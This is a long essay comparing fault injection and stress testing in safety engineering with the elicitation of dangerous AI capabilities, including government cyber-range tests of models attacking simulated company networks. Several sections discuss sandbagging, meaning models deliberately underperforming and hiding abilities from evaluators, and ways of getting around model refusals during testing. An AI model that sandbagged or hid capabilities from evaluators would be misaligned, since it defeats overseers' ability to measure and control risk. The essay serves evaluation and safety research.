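# Fault Injection and Stress Testing Compared with Eliciting Dangerous AI Capabilities

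## Searching for behaviour that must not occur

Some safety claims state that a system will not, or cannot, do something. The maker of a lift claims that the controller will never release the brake unless someone has called for a journey. The developer of an AI model claims that the model cannot attack a company's computer network. Watching either system on an ordinary day provides little evidence for the claim, since the behaviour would probably be rare even if the claim were false. Testers therefore try to provoke it. Engineers corrupt the controller's memory or feed it readings from a broken sensor, and watch the brake. AI evaluators instead help the model with better instructions, software tools and sometimes extra training, and watch how far into the network it gets.

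Engineers call their methods fault injection, robustness testing and stress testing. Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and observed the effect. AI evaluators call their work elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. For language models, the practice is only a few years old. In both fields, a tester who finds the forbidden behaviour has shown that it can occur, but one who finds nothing has to explain how good the search was.

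### One counterexample against any number of passes

The claim about the lift is that, in every situation the controller could meet, the brake stays shut unless someone has asked for it to open. A situation here is a combination of sensor readings, timing, load, temperature and internal state. A single situation in which the brake opens unasked refutes the claim, but proving the claim by testing would require testing every situation.

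Karl Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry. He argued that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, while one swan of another colour refutes it by ordinary deduction. Popper would call a theory "corroborated" once it had withstood "detailed and severe tests", but he refused to call it true, or even probable, on that ground. Engineers are less strict and, under suitable assumptions, use a run of passed tests to put a bound on the failure rate. Popper's insistence on severity still applies to their tests, because a thousand runs with the lift idle at room temperature corroborate hardly anything.

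Popper also conceded that a determined defender can escape any refutation by adding a special assumption after the event, changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. In testing, a manufacturer shown an open brake can reply that no real power supply would dip in that way, and a developer shown a successful attack can attribute it to the evaluators' tools rather than the model. Such replies are sometimes correct. Popper's remedy was to adopt a method that excludes these escapes. For a tester, that means agreeing on the permitted disturbances, or the permitted help, before anyone sees a result.

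The claim about the AI model has the same logical form as the claim about the lift, though the word "unable" makes this harder to see. A model is able to attack a network if at least one way of asking and equipping it leads to success, so calling it unable means that no way does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns to illustrate why such a claim is hard to establish, since failing to see one in a particular place does not show that nobody could see one somewhere else. Similarly, an evaluator who has tried forty prompts without success has not shown that every other prompt would fail.

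The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs" but never their absence. People usually repeat the remark without the argument behind it, which concerns a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. (In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed 2¹⁴ multiplications per second and arrived at 30,000 years.) The machine would therefore perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample was not enough, since it could miss whole classes of critical cases.

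The problem grows with the size of the program. Dijkstra estimated that a program with *N* components, each correct with probability *p*, has roughly a *pᴺ* chance of being correct as a whole. For a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that chance is about 37 per cent.

The remark has an exception. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input when the set of inputs is finite, and can also narrow the claim until it fits the tests, for example to dates within 10,000 years of today. That range holds about seven million dates, which a computer can check quickly. The same method might work for a small enough piece of brake logic, but it will not work for a language model. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a list of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible requests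 that are only ten pieces long.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Someone who knows how a multiplier is built can argue that if certain cases work, the others must work too. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), his Turing Award lecture, he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs and urged programmers to develop a program and the proof of its correctness together. His proposal depends on an internal structure that people designed to be understood, which a lift controller can have. A language model's internal workings are produced by training, and nobody designed them to support a proof, so evaluators still have to rely mostly on sampling.

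### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech treats the words as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error, and may be a defect inside the system or a disturbance from outside.

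Suppose a burst of electromagnetic radiation hits the lift controller. The burst is the fault. It flips a stored value from "no journey requested" to "journey requested", and the wrong value is the error. If the controller then reads the value and opens the brake, the lift has a failure. But the program may overwrite the value first, and then nobody outside notices. According to Avižienis and colleagues, many errors end that way. Faults can also lie dormant until a particular input activates them, and in large, complex software most of the design faults that remain after development depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. So if the brake stays shut in a test, the controller may be sound, but it may also have a defect that the test did not activate, or an error may have disappeared before it caused a failure.

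*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing faults or errors into a system to see whether its defences hold. For example, an engineer can flip a stored bit on purpose instead of waiting for radiation to flip it. Engineers can use the results to estimate *fault tolerance coverage*, the probability that the system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred.

*Robustness testing* means feeding a system invalid or unexpected inputs and watching for failures. The guide *Robustness testing*, from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, quotes the usual definition of robustness as the degree to which a system operates correctly under exceptional inputs or stressful conditions. It adds that in practice testers mostly accept a program as robust if it does not crash or hang. By that standard, a controller that opened the brake in response to invalid input would pass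 if it kept running.

*Stress testing* means running a system at or beyond its limits. In software those are usually limits of workload, but the software-testing company imbus's glossary entry *stress testing* also covers running a system with too little memory or too few servers. *Stress Test*, from the engineering association IEEE, describes testers who flood a web server with several times the requests it was designed for, to see whether it degrades gracefully and recovers afterwards. Hardware engineers apply heat and humidity for similar purposes.

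### Language models and the help they can get

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until it predicts a large body of text well, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The *prompt* is the text a user supplies. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. A *scaffold* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can run a command, read the result and select its next action. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists such as professional penetration testers personally try to obtain dangerous help or behaviour from the model.

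*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes more modest techniques. Evaluators can word a prompt so that the model breaks a task into parts, or generate many answers and keep the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would have. Without them, a test can measure performance well below what the model is capable of, which evaluators call *under-elicitation*.

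*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, describes a set of hacking exercises, the harder of which proved very difficult for both novices and technically trained participants, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of those exercises in under an hour if they install Claude Code, a scaffold that lets a model work directly on the user's computer. The models also improved over that period, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the scaffold. Still, a conclusion from the chatbot trials that AI could not get a novice through those exercises would soon have been wrong.

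The amount of computation also affects how well a model performs in these tests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack on a company. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the evaluators multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, and they saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) brought gains of up to 59 per cent. A claim that a model cannot complete an attack is therefore incomplete unless it states the computing budget.

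### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, informally distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, and say they know of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

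Their example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable because, if the answers improve, the model already had the knowledge. Including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the model could look the words up, and its score would mostly reflect the dictionary.

A model therefore has a capability if even one good prompt brings it out, so saying that it lacks the capability is a claim about all reasonable prompts, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues also conclude that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that brings it out may exist but be hard to find. If such a prompt exists and the evaluator does not know it, they call the capability *hidden* from that evaluator. A capability can stay hidden for innocent reasons. For example, they cite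 earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. It could also stay hidden because the model is *sandbagging*, or performing below its ability in a test. To study the problem in a controlled setting, they trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

The definition covers abilities that people could extract by prompting a model through its developer's service. It leaves out those that light fine-tuning would bring out, which matter as soon as outsiders can download the model or pay to fine-tune it. Tools are a further difficulty. A command line helps a model attack a network, but a real attacker would have one anyway, so testing the model without it would reveal little about the danger.

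A claim that a model lacks a capability also holds only for the version that the evaluators tested. In May 2026 AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved state, of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten are enough to disprove a claim that the model cannot do the task, though that rate may be too low to be useful to some criminals.

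Careful evaluators limit their negative findings to what they observed. When the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) stated that the capabilities "we observed" did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This describes the result of one search and does not establish a limit on what the model can do. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that, on preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the most dangerous level of hacking ability under its own policy.

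### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Discussions of AI safety often blur *propensity*, what a model tends to do, with *capability*, what it could do if it tried. Refusal rates measure propensity, while the "Critical" level concerns capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to persuade the models to comply, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for disallowed hacking help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular found that Astra was the stronger attacker.

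Testing the claim that a model will not help with an attack requires a different search from testing the claim that it cannot carry one out. To test the first claim, evaluators look for a prompt that gets around the model's refusal. Refusals get in the way of testing the second, because a refused task gives no information about the model's skill. Some evaluators therefore use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.

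The promise about the lift brake is a "will not" claim. The motor and the brake are physically able to perform the forbidden action, and they do so legitimately hundreds of times a day. The engineer wants to know whether anything can make them do it at the wrong moment. In that respect, fault injection is more like attacking a model's refusals than measuring its abilities.

### Defences under disturbance, abilities with help

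An engineer who injects faults starts from a defence that the lift's designers have built in, such as a second processor that checks the first, and tests whether it still works when something goes wrong. An evaluator who elicits capabilities doesn't yet know whether the model has the ability in question, and tests what the model can do when it is helped.

The engineer usually also has a written specification of correct behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues say that the specification for a dependable system should include the classes of faults its makers expect, the environment it will work in, and the acceptable frequency and severity of failures. With such a specification, two engineers who see the brake open can agree that the lift has failed. The evaluator usually has no comparable document stating how well a given model should do at attacking networks, and so cannot tell from a low score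 alone whether the model has reached its limit or the prompt was badly written.

The contrast is one of degree. Specifications can be faulty, for instance because they omit a class of faults, and much robustness testing uses no specification beyond "does not crash". AI developers, meanwhile, have begun to define which abilities would count as dangerous. One way a model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is by being able to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. Evaluators can test against this threshold, but they cannot use it to tell whether a model that scored below it was performing at its full ability.

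## Choosing which disturbances and which help to allow

Before they start, testers have to decide what they may do to the system. For the lift, they must decide whether the power supply may dip by a tenth or by half, and whether two sensors may break at once. For a language model, they must decide which tools and how much computation and expert advice it may have. Testers may pass a system that will fail in service if they allow too little, and they will find failures that no user would ever meet if they allow too much.

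### Four sets that define a campaign

Engineers have an established way of writing these decisions down, which comes from LAAS, a French research laboratory in Toulouse. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a campaign by four sets:

- *F*, the faults that the engineers may inject.
- *A*, the activations, meaning the data and activity that the system is processing when the fault is present.
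- *R*, the readouts that the engineers record.
- *M*, the measures that they calculate from the other three sets.

For the brake controller, *F* might contain a single flipped bit anywhere in memory, a door sensor stuck at one reading, and a supply dip of up to 20 per cent. *A* might contain an idle lift, a journey with a full load, and a passenger pressing a button as the doors close. The readouts could be the brake's position every millisecond and any alarm the controller raises. The engineers could use these to calculate the share of errors the controller handled and the average time it took to raise an alarm.

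People tend to forget the activations, which determine whether an injected fault has any effect. If a lift controller reads a memory location only while the doors are closing, flipping a bit there has no effect on an idle lift. Arlat and colleagues call such an experiment non-significant when the aim is to judge how well the defences cope with errors, because no error reached them. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults, 400 of which never become active, and the controller handles 594 of the other 600. Its error coverage is 594/600, or 99.0 per cent. An engineer who counted the 400 dormant faults as successes would report 99.4 per cent, and would put the share of errors that get through at 0.6 per cent instead of 1.0 per cent.

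The readouts limit what the engineers can conclude. Sometimes the brake stays shut although the controller never detected an error. Arlat and colleagues point out that this case is hard to diagnose, because the error may still be hidden in the system or an unobserved mechanism may have removed it. An engineer who recorded only the brake's position could not tell which had happened.

Engineers also have to stop watching at some point. If they are waiting for an alarm and it comes after the cut-off, they count the error as missed and so underestimate coverage. Arlat and colleagues accept this because the estimate errs on the side of caution. But if engineers are waiting for a forbidden event, stopping too early makes the system look safer than it is. For example, if they watch for ten seconds and the brake opens on the eleventh, they will record a pass.

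### Faults that never occur and faults left out

How closely the injected faults must resemble real ones depends on the purpose of the campaign. Engineers who want to find and repair weaknesses in the defences can use any fault that exposes one. For predicting how often the defences will work in service, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the activations at random from those expected in operation.

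A small calculation shows why the mixture matters. Suppose nine in ten of the faults that strike real lift controllers are flipped bits, which this controller handles 99 per cent of the time, and one in ten are broken sensors, which it handles 80 per cent of the time. Its true coverage is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971,

so about 3 per cent of faults get through. Engineers who injected the two kinds equally often would conclude that more than 10 per cent get through, while engineers who injected only flipped bits would conclude that 1 per cent do. All of them would have tested the same controller without making a mistake in any single experiment.

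For hardware, engineers can estimate the mixture of faults from field records and physical measurements. The mixture of programming mistakes is harder to estimate, because the ones that matter are those nobody has found yet. An injected mistake is *representative* if it resembles the mistakes that remain in a program after its developers finish testing it. A mistake that their ordinary tests would catch is not representative, because it would probably never reach a customer.

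*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and two co-authors, 2013) examined how often injected mistakes meet this standard. The researchers ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using a leading technique for planting programming mistakes. They then checked whether the mistakes were detected by the systems' regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to make sure nothing has broken. Up to 72 per cent were unrepresentative because the tests consistently caught them. Whether a mistake was representative depended on its location in the program, so the researchers proposed a classification algorithm that automatically removes the unrepresentative ones.

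The 72 per cent figure is the upper end of their results, and the share can be much smaller. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (2010), Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues planted over 40,000 mistakes in a database system and ran its test suite 2 million times. Based on the conditions that trigger each mistake, they concluded that 15 per cent would not realistically have escaped testing. The standard also depends on the quality of the tests. A company with a poor test suite lets more of the obvious mistakes reach its customers, so more of the obvious injected mistakes would be realistic for that company.

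Filtering out irrelevant faults does not make up for faults that the injection tool cannot produce. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) compared a set of real programming mistakes with what a tool called Xception could imitate. They found that Xception could not reproduce about 44 per cent of the mistakes, and concluded that other tools of its type had similar limitations. When a campaign finds no failures, missing faults are a more dangerous error than irrelevant ones. An engineer can spend some time examining an irrelevant failure and then dismiss it, but a missing fault leaves no trace in the results, so the system appears to have passed.

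Unrealistic faults are worth injecting when the aim is to break something. Natella, Winter and colleagues note in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that crude methods such as flipping bits or passing random values have exposed weaknesses in fragile systems, although nobody knew whether the resulting errors resembled those that real bugs cause. An engineer can repair a weakness found this way without knowing how often it would have mattered. But the same results become misleading when someone turns them into a percentage and presents it as the system's reliability.

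### Why evaluators improve a model before testing it

AI evaluators can make the same two mistakes when choosing which help to allow. If they give a model help that no attacker could obtain, its success may be irrelevant. They can also leave out help that attackers will have, and then the model's failure is falsely reassuring.

Evaluators usually improve a model before testing it, although testing it exactly as its developer supplies it would be simpler. They do this partly because other people may improve it later. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the internal numbers set by training, can fine-tune it. That includes the developer's own employees, anyone who steals the weights, and the public if the developer releases them.

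Keeping the weights secure removes that worry, but users can still try different prompts and connect the model to different tools. When a great many people do this, it is hard to predict how much capability the most successful will elicit.

Outside evaluators have another reason to elicit a model's abilities, since they may not trust the developer. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do if the evaluators actively try to bring that ability out.

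None of these reasons requires evaluators to give a model every conceivable improvement. Evaluators rarely have time to do all of that work themselves. They are trying to estimate what somebody else could plausibly get from the model with further work, so they need some idea of who that would be.

### Standing in for an attacker, and for the unexpected

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines the purpose of a capability evaluation as setting an upper limit on some measure of the harm a model will do in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden ways into a system) the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators can't run the real deployment in advance, so they give the model a similar task, get the best performance they can, and use the result to estimate the limit.

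The essay distinguishes two reasons for seeking that best performance. In *human-bounding* elicitation, evaluators want to know how much danger a person could create by building a scaffold around the model, fine-tuning it or prompting it cleverly. In *generalization-bounding* elicitation, they want to know what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that it did not show in testing. For example, a model that had been sandbagging might stop once it was in use. A lift engineer can similarly distinguish between a vandal tampering with the controller and a combination of sensor readings that nobody foresaw.

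In both cases the evaluators use a substitute that must be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. The essay calls this a "bounding adversary". When the substitute stands in for people, evaluators can judge it by comparing its labour and skill with theirs. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists would probably fail too.

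The contractors could not match everyone in the world who experiments with openly available models. Redwood Research argues that this need not matter, since a lone terrorist can use only the methods that those people publish, and the red team can read the same publications. But the argument covers only methods available at the time of the evaluation, and no developer can match the improvements that the whole machine-learning research community will make over the coming years. A developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and, if it has kept the weights secure, respond to worse results. It can't withdraw a model whose weights it has already published.

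Hiring more people helps much less with generalization-bounding elicitation, because the problem may lie in how the model responds to being tested. Besides sandbagging, the essay describes models that keep an aversion to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training, and models that could work out a better approach but instead imitate what a human would write. Evaluators have to argue that their methods would have overcome each such cause of poor performance. Even a team far more skilled than any likely attacker could get a falsely low score if the model held back from everyone who tested it.

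AISI also uses elicitation to represent particular attackers, whom it describes by their technical skill in applying elicitation techniques, their expertise in the subject, and their access to computing power. Subject expertise matters because an attacker has to write useful prompts and recognise a good answer. Computing power matters because some techniques, such as running several copies of a model that criticise one another, need a lot of it. An evaluator concerned about a lone criminal might therefore allow a publicly available scaffold and a modest budget, but would need specialists, a purpose-built scaffold and far more computation to represent a hostile government.

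Such profiles go out of date quickly. In RAND's hacking exercises, novices who had struggled with chatbots in 2025 could later succeed by installing a scaffold someone else had built. An evaluator who had ruled out agent scaffolds because novices could not build them would have underestimated what novices could do.

### AISI's test on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported a test in which the choice of conditions affects almost every conclusion. It used Zero Energy, its simulation of the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as AISI's hardest network so far, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems and left them to work out how.

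GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, after an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

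AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automated security software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI considered their position equivalent to that of an attacker with a foothold in the network.

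When test conditions make a task easier than a real attack, a success supports weaker conclusions and a failure supports stronger ones. Harder conditions have the opposite effect.

| Condition | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | It has the skill, but safeguards might stop an ordinary user from getting at it | The developer's safeguards do not explain the failure |
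| Nobody responding to intruders | It can get through an unwatched network, but might be caught on a watched one | Defenders would have made the task harder still, so the failure counts for more |
| Extra access at the start | It can get from a foothold to control, but might not get a foothold by itself | It failed even with a head start, so the failure counts for more |
| No internet access | The success counts for more, since a real attacker would have had it | The restriction might explain the failure |
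| Limited time and computation | The success counts for more, since some attackers could spend more | A larger budget might have changed the result |

Other conditions are harder to classify. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI had switched off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zorz reports that AISI itself listed these limits, along with the narrow goal.

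The Astra results show that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold when nobody is defending it. Almost any criminal could afford the $168 to try, but they would need a version of the model that did not refuse. The test is therefore most relevant to people who steal the weights, find a reliable way around the safeguards, or already have approved access to a more permissive version.

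Sol had a head start, no defenders to face and no refusals to overcome, so its failures are more informative than they would have been in a realistic attack. They still do not show that Sol lacks the ability. Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI's earlier tests lend this some support, because performance in them kept rising with the computing budget.

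The conditions also bear on OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by carrying out new "end-to-end" attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results support the rating. The models devised their own approach from such a goal, but "end-to-end" describes only loosely an attack that began with something close to a foothold. The next version of the network will have separate tests for starting from outside and starting from a foothold.

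In September, Irregular had observed no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, because the evaluators used different targets and the models had an unintended advantage on AISI's targets. But anyone who had taken Irregular's report as a statement of the model's limits would have been badly surprised in December.

### The case against generous conditions

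A critic could object that tests like this one overstate the danger, because real companies employ people who watch for intruders and the public cannot use a model without its safeguards. AISI had acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its simulated networks lacked the active defenders and the penalties for setting off alerts that a well-defended company would have.

There is evidence that the lack of defenders matters. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. An unmonitored network therefore mainly tests exploitation, where Astra had improved, and hardly tests evasion. The difference between the two models might be smaller on a network with alert defenders, but nobody has yet run that comparison on Zero Energy.

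Tests that exaggerate risk also do harm. OpenAI restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users, so a rating that was too high would keep a useful tool from network security professionals. Similarly, if a controller fails a test because engineers simulated a power dip that no real supply would produce, the manufacturer pays for protection that no passenger needs.

Establishing an upper bound on what a model can do requires test conditions that favor the model. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot take over a company's network. If the model was tested against alert defenders and failed, the claim holds only for companies whose defenders are at least as good, and many companies have none. If the model fails even when nobody is watching, the claim doesn't depend on the defenders. Similarly, a developer that relies on refusals to keep the score down must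 also show that nobody can get around them.

This is a good reason to use generous conditions to support a negative claim, but not to treat a success under those conditions as a forecast of what will happen to real companies. To make that forecast, evaluators need representative conditions, just as engineers need a representative mixture of faults to predict how a controller will behave in service. An evaluator with the resources for both could start with the conditions most favourable to the model and, if it succeeds, add the defenders and safeguards back one at a time to see which of them stops it.

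AISI's test gave the models more access than a typical attacker starts with, but less support than a determined attacker could arrange. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results, which AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. If both Astra models had failed, AISI would still have had to show that the missing support was not the reason.

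## Injecting faults into hardware and software

Once engineers have decided which faults to allow, they repeat a short experiment many times, changing the fault, its location or its timing. A campaign can take thousands of experiments, so a computer usually runs them unattended. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes the usual equipment: an injector with a library of faults, a workload generator that keeps the target busy, a monitor, a controller that runs the experiment, and software that collects and analyses the data.

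### One experiment, from reference run to reset

An experiment needs a fault-free run for comparison. For the brake controller, engineers could simulate a journey, record every command sent to the brake, and then repeat the journey with a fault. The comparison works only if the controller always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Otherwise, something other than the fault might have changed a command.

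Engineers can also run a fault-free copy of the target system alongside it for comparison. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) describes doing this with MARS, a fault-tolerant computer system from the Vienna University of Technology. The researchers injected faults into one node of a small network while a second, the "golden node", ran the same program undisturbed and a third compared the messages from both. The program steered a ball around a circular path on a tilting plate, but the researchers used simulated camera data instead of a real plate. Long runs without faults confirmed that fault-free nodes produced identical messages in the same order. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the golden node, because they have no second copy of the model that they know is performing at its full ability.

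The next step is to choose a fault, a location and a time. Engineers often let the computer choose at random and save its choices, so that they can trace a surprising result to its cause. They also need a workload that gives the target something important to do. Researchers at the University of Virginia, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tested a scaled-down reactor protection system, the computer that shuts down a reactor when sensor readings become dangerous. NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012) describes how each trial ran:

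1. The control program restarted the target, whose self-tests checked for errors left over from the previous trial. If the target did not report that it was healthy, the trial ended there.
2. The program supplied simulated sensor readings from a reactor running normally.
3. The readings changed to those of an accident in which the reactor loses its coolant.
4. The injector flipped one or more bits in the target's processor or memory.
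5. The program recorded the target's outputs and error messages until a 12-second limit expired.
6. It saved the results and reset the target.

Engineers then classify the outcome. A faulty MARS node could detect the error and shut itself down, miss a message without detecting anything, send a well-formed message with the wrong content, or send a message at a forbidden time and disturb the other nodes. The designers had promised *fail silence*: a faulty node would never send anything that a healthy node might mistake for a valid message or that would disrupt the network. Wrong content and bad timing violated fail silence, while a missing message did not, though Arlat and colleagues still did not count it as normal operation.

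If an error survives into the next trial, engineers may blame the wrong fault for its effects. To prevent this on MARS, the node that compared the messages cut power to the faulty node, and the program was reloaded before the next injection.

### What each kind of injector can reach

Engineers can force a signal at a chip's pins by touching them with a probe or by fitting a special socket between the chip and its circuit board. The chip then receives a 0 where it should have received a 1, or the reverse. This gives good control over where and when the fault occurs, but it requires special hardware, and too much current from a probe can destroy the target. Engineers can also reach only the pins, so they can imitate a fault inside the chip only by reproducing its effects at the pins. More of the circuit is out of reach in dense chips, and fast clocks make it harder to inject a fault at a chosen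 moment.

Radiation can reach the inside of the chip. In the MARS experiments, the chip sat in a small vacuum chamber next to californium-252, which emits heavy ions that flip bits at random places. Engineers cannot choose which bit flips or when, so they cannot repeat an individual experiment, though the overall results were similar for different specimens of the same chip. Moving the chip into the chamber can delay its signals. An ion can also cause a *latch-up*, in which part of the chip starts to conduct a large current and may burn out, so the researchers added a device that cut the power when the current rose too high.

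Electromagnetic interference is common in vehicles and factories, and engineers can reproduce it with a commercial generator. They place the circuit board between two charged plates or hold a probe over one chip. The interference is hard to confine to the intended target. In the MARS experiments with plates, the network transceivers were more sensitive than the computer under test, so the researchers tried a probe. Small changes in voltage also produced very different results, and one campaign's results were so odd that the researchers left them out of their comparison.

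Software injection costs much less because it requires no special hardware. Engineers can alter a program or its data before loading it, or use a timer or an added instruction to change a value while the program runs. They can choose the exact bit and, if they make the change before loading, repeat the experiment almost perfectly. But software cannot reach some parts of the machine, and a fault in a rarely used routine may do nothing during the test. An injector that works while the program is running can also disturb it in ways unrelated to the injected fault. The NRC study reports a similar problem with a hardware debugging device that halted the processor, changed a value and let it continue. When the researchers tried to time these changes precisely, the pause often set off the target's watchdog timer, which checks that the computer is still responding, and ruined the trial.

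Simulation lets engineers inject faults into a circuit before anyone has built it, while design changes are still cheap. They can alter any signal the simulation represents, but they learn nothing about interactions it leaves out. Hsueh and colleagues note that early simulations rest on simplified assumptions because designers have not yet decided the details.

To imitate programmers' mistakes, which none of these methods is mainly designed to do, engineers make small changes to the code, such as deleting a check, reversing a comparison or failing to set a variable. (Testers also use such changes to judge their own tests, which is called mutation testing.) Engineers need access to the code and have to prepare and run a separate faulty version for each mistake. Small changes are also poor imitations of larger errors, such as a programmer misunderstanding what the brake was supposed to do.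 Madeira and colleagues found that bit-flipping tools cannot reproduce many real programming mistakes either.

### Almost 20,000 faults in a network controller

The French laboratory LAAS built Messaline, a tool for injecting faults at the pins of chips. It could inject faults at up to 32 points at once, and its sensors detected whether each fault had produced an error. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) proposed using physical injection on working prototypes to test the prototypes' defences. LAAS used Messaline to test how well a computerised railway interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, diagnosed faults. It also tested whether a faulty node would fall silent in Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant computer network.

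In 1993 Arlat and colleagues published detailed figures for Delta-4. Their test network had four nodes, each consisting of a main computer and a network controller. A faulty controller was supposed to detect its own error and disconnect its node, leaving the other three to carry on. The researchers injected faults into one node's controller by forcing pins on 86 chips to 0 or 1, up to three pins at a time. Most faults were intermittent, because the researchers considered these the most likely kind, but some were permanent or occurred only once. Meanwhile, the nodes exchanged two kinds of traffic in varying patterns, to give the faults different opportunities to take effect.

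The researchers ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, which would take more than two months without a break. They counted a fault as tolerated if the three healthy nodes kept communicating correctly. Otherwise, one or more healthy nodes disconnected as well. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of the faults that produced an error.

| Controller and communication software | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two lost | All three lost |
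|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking, version 2 | 85.02 | 8.73 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
| Limited self-checking, version 2.3 | 90.32 | 7.79 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Enhanced self-checking, version 2.5 | 99.55 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In the first version, about one fault in seven spread beyond the faulty node. The engineers used these failures to debug the communication software and tested several releases. The largest improvement came with a new controller that used duplicated circuits to check itself. Arlat and colleagues attributed this improvement mainly to the hardware, because the newest software made no significant difference when they ran it on the old controller.

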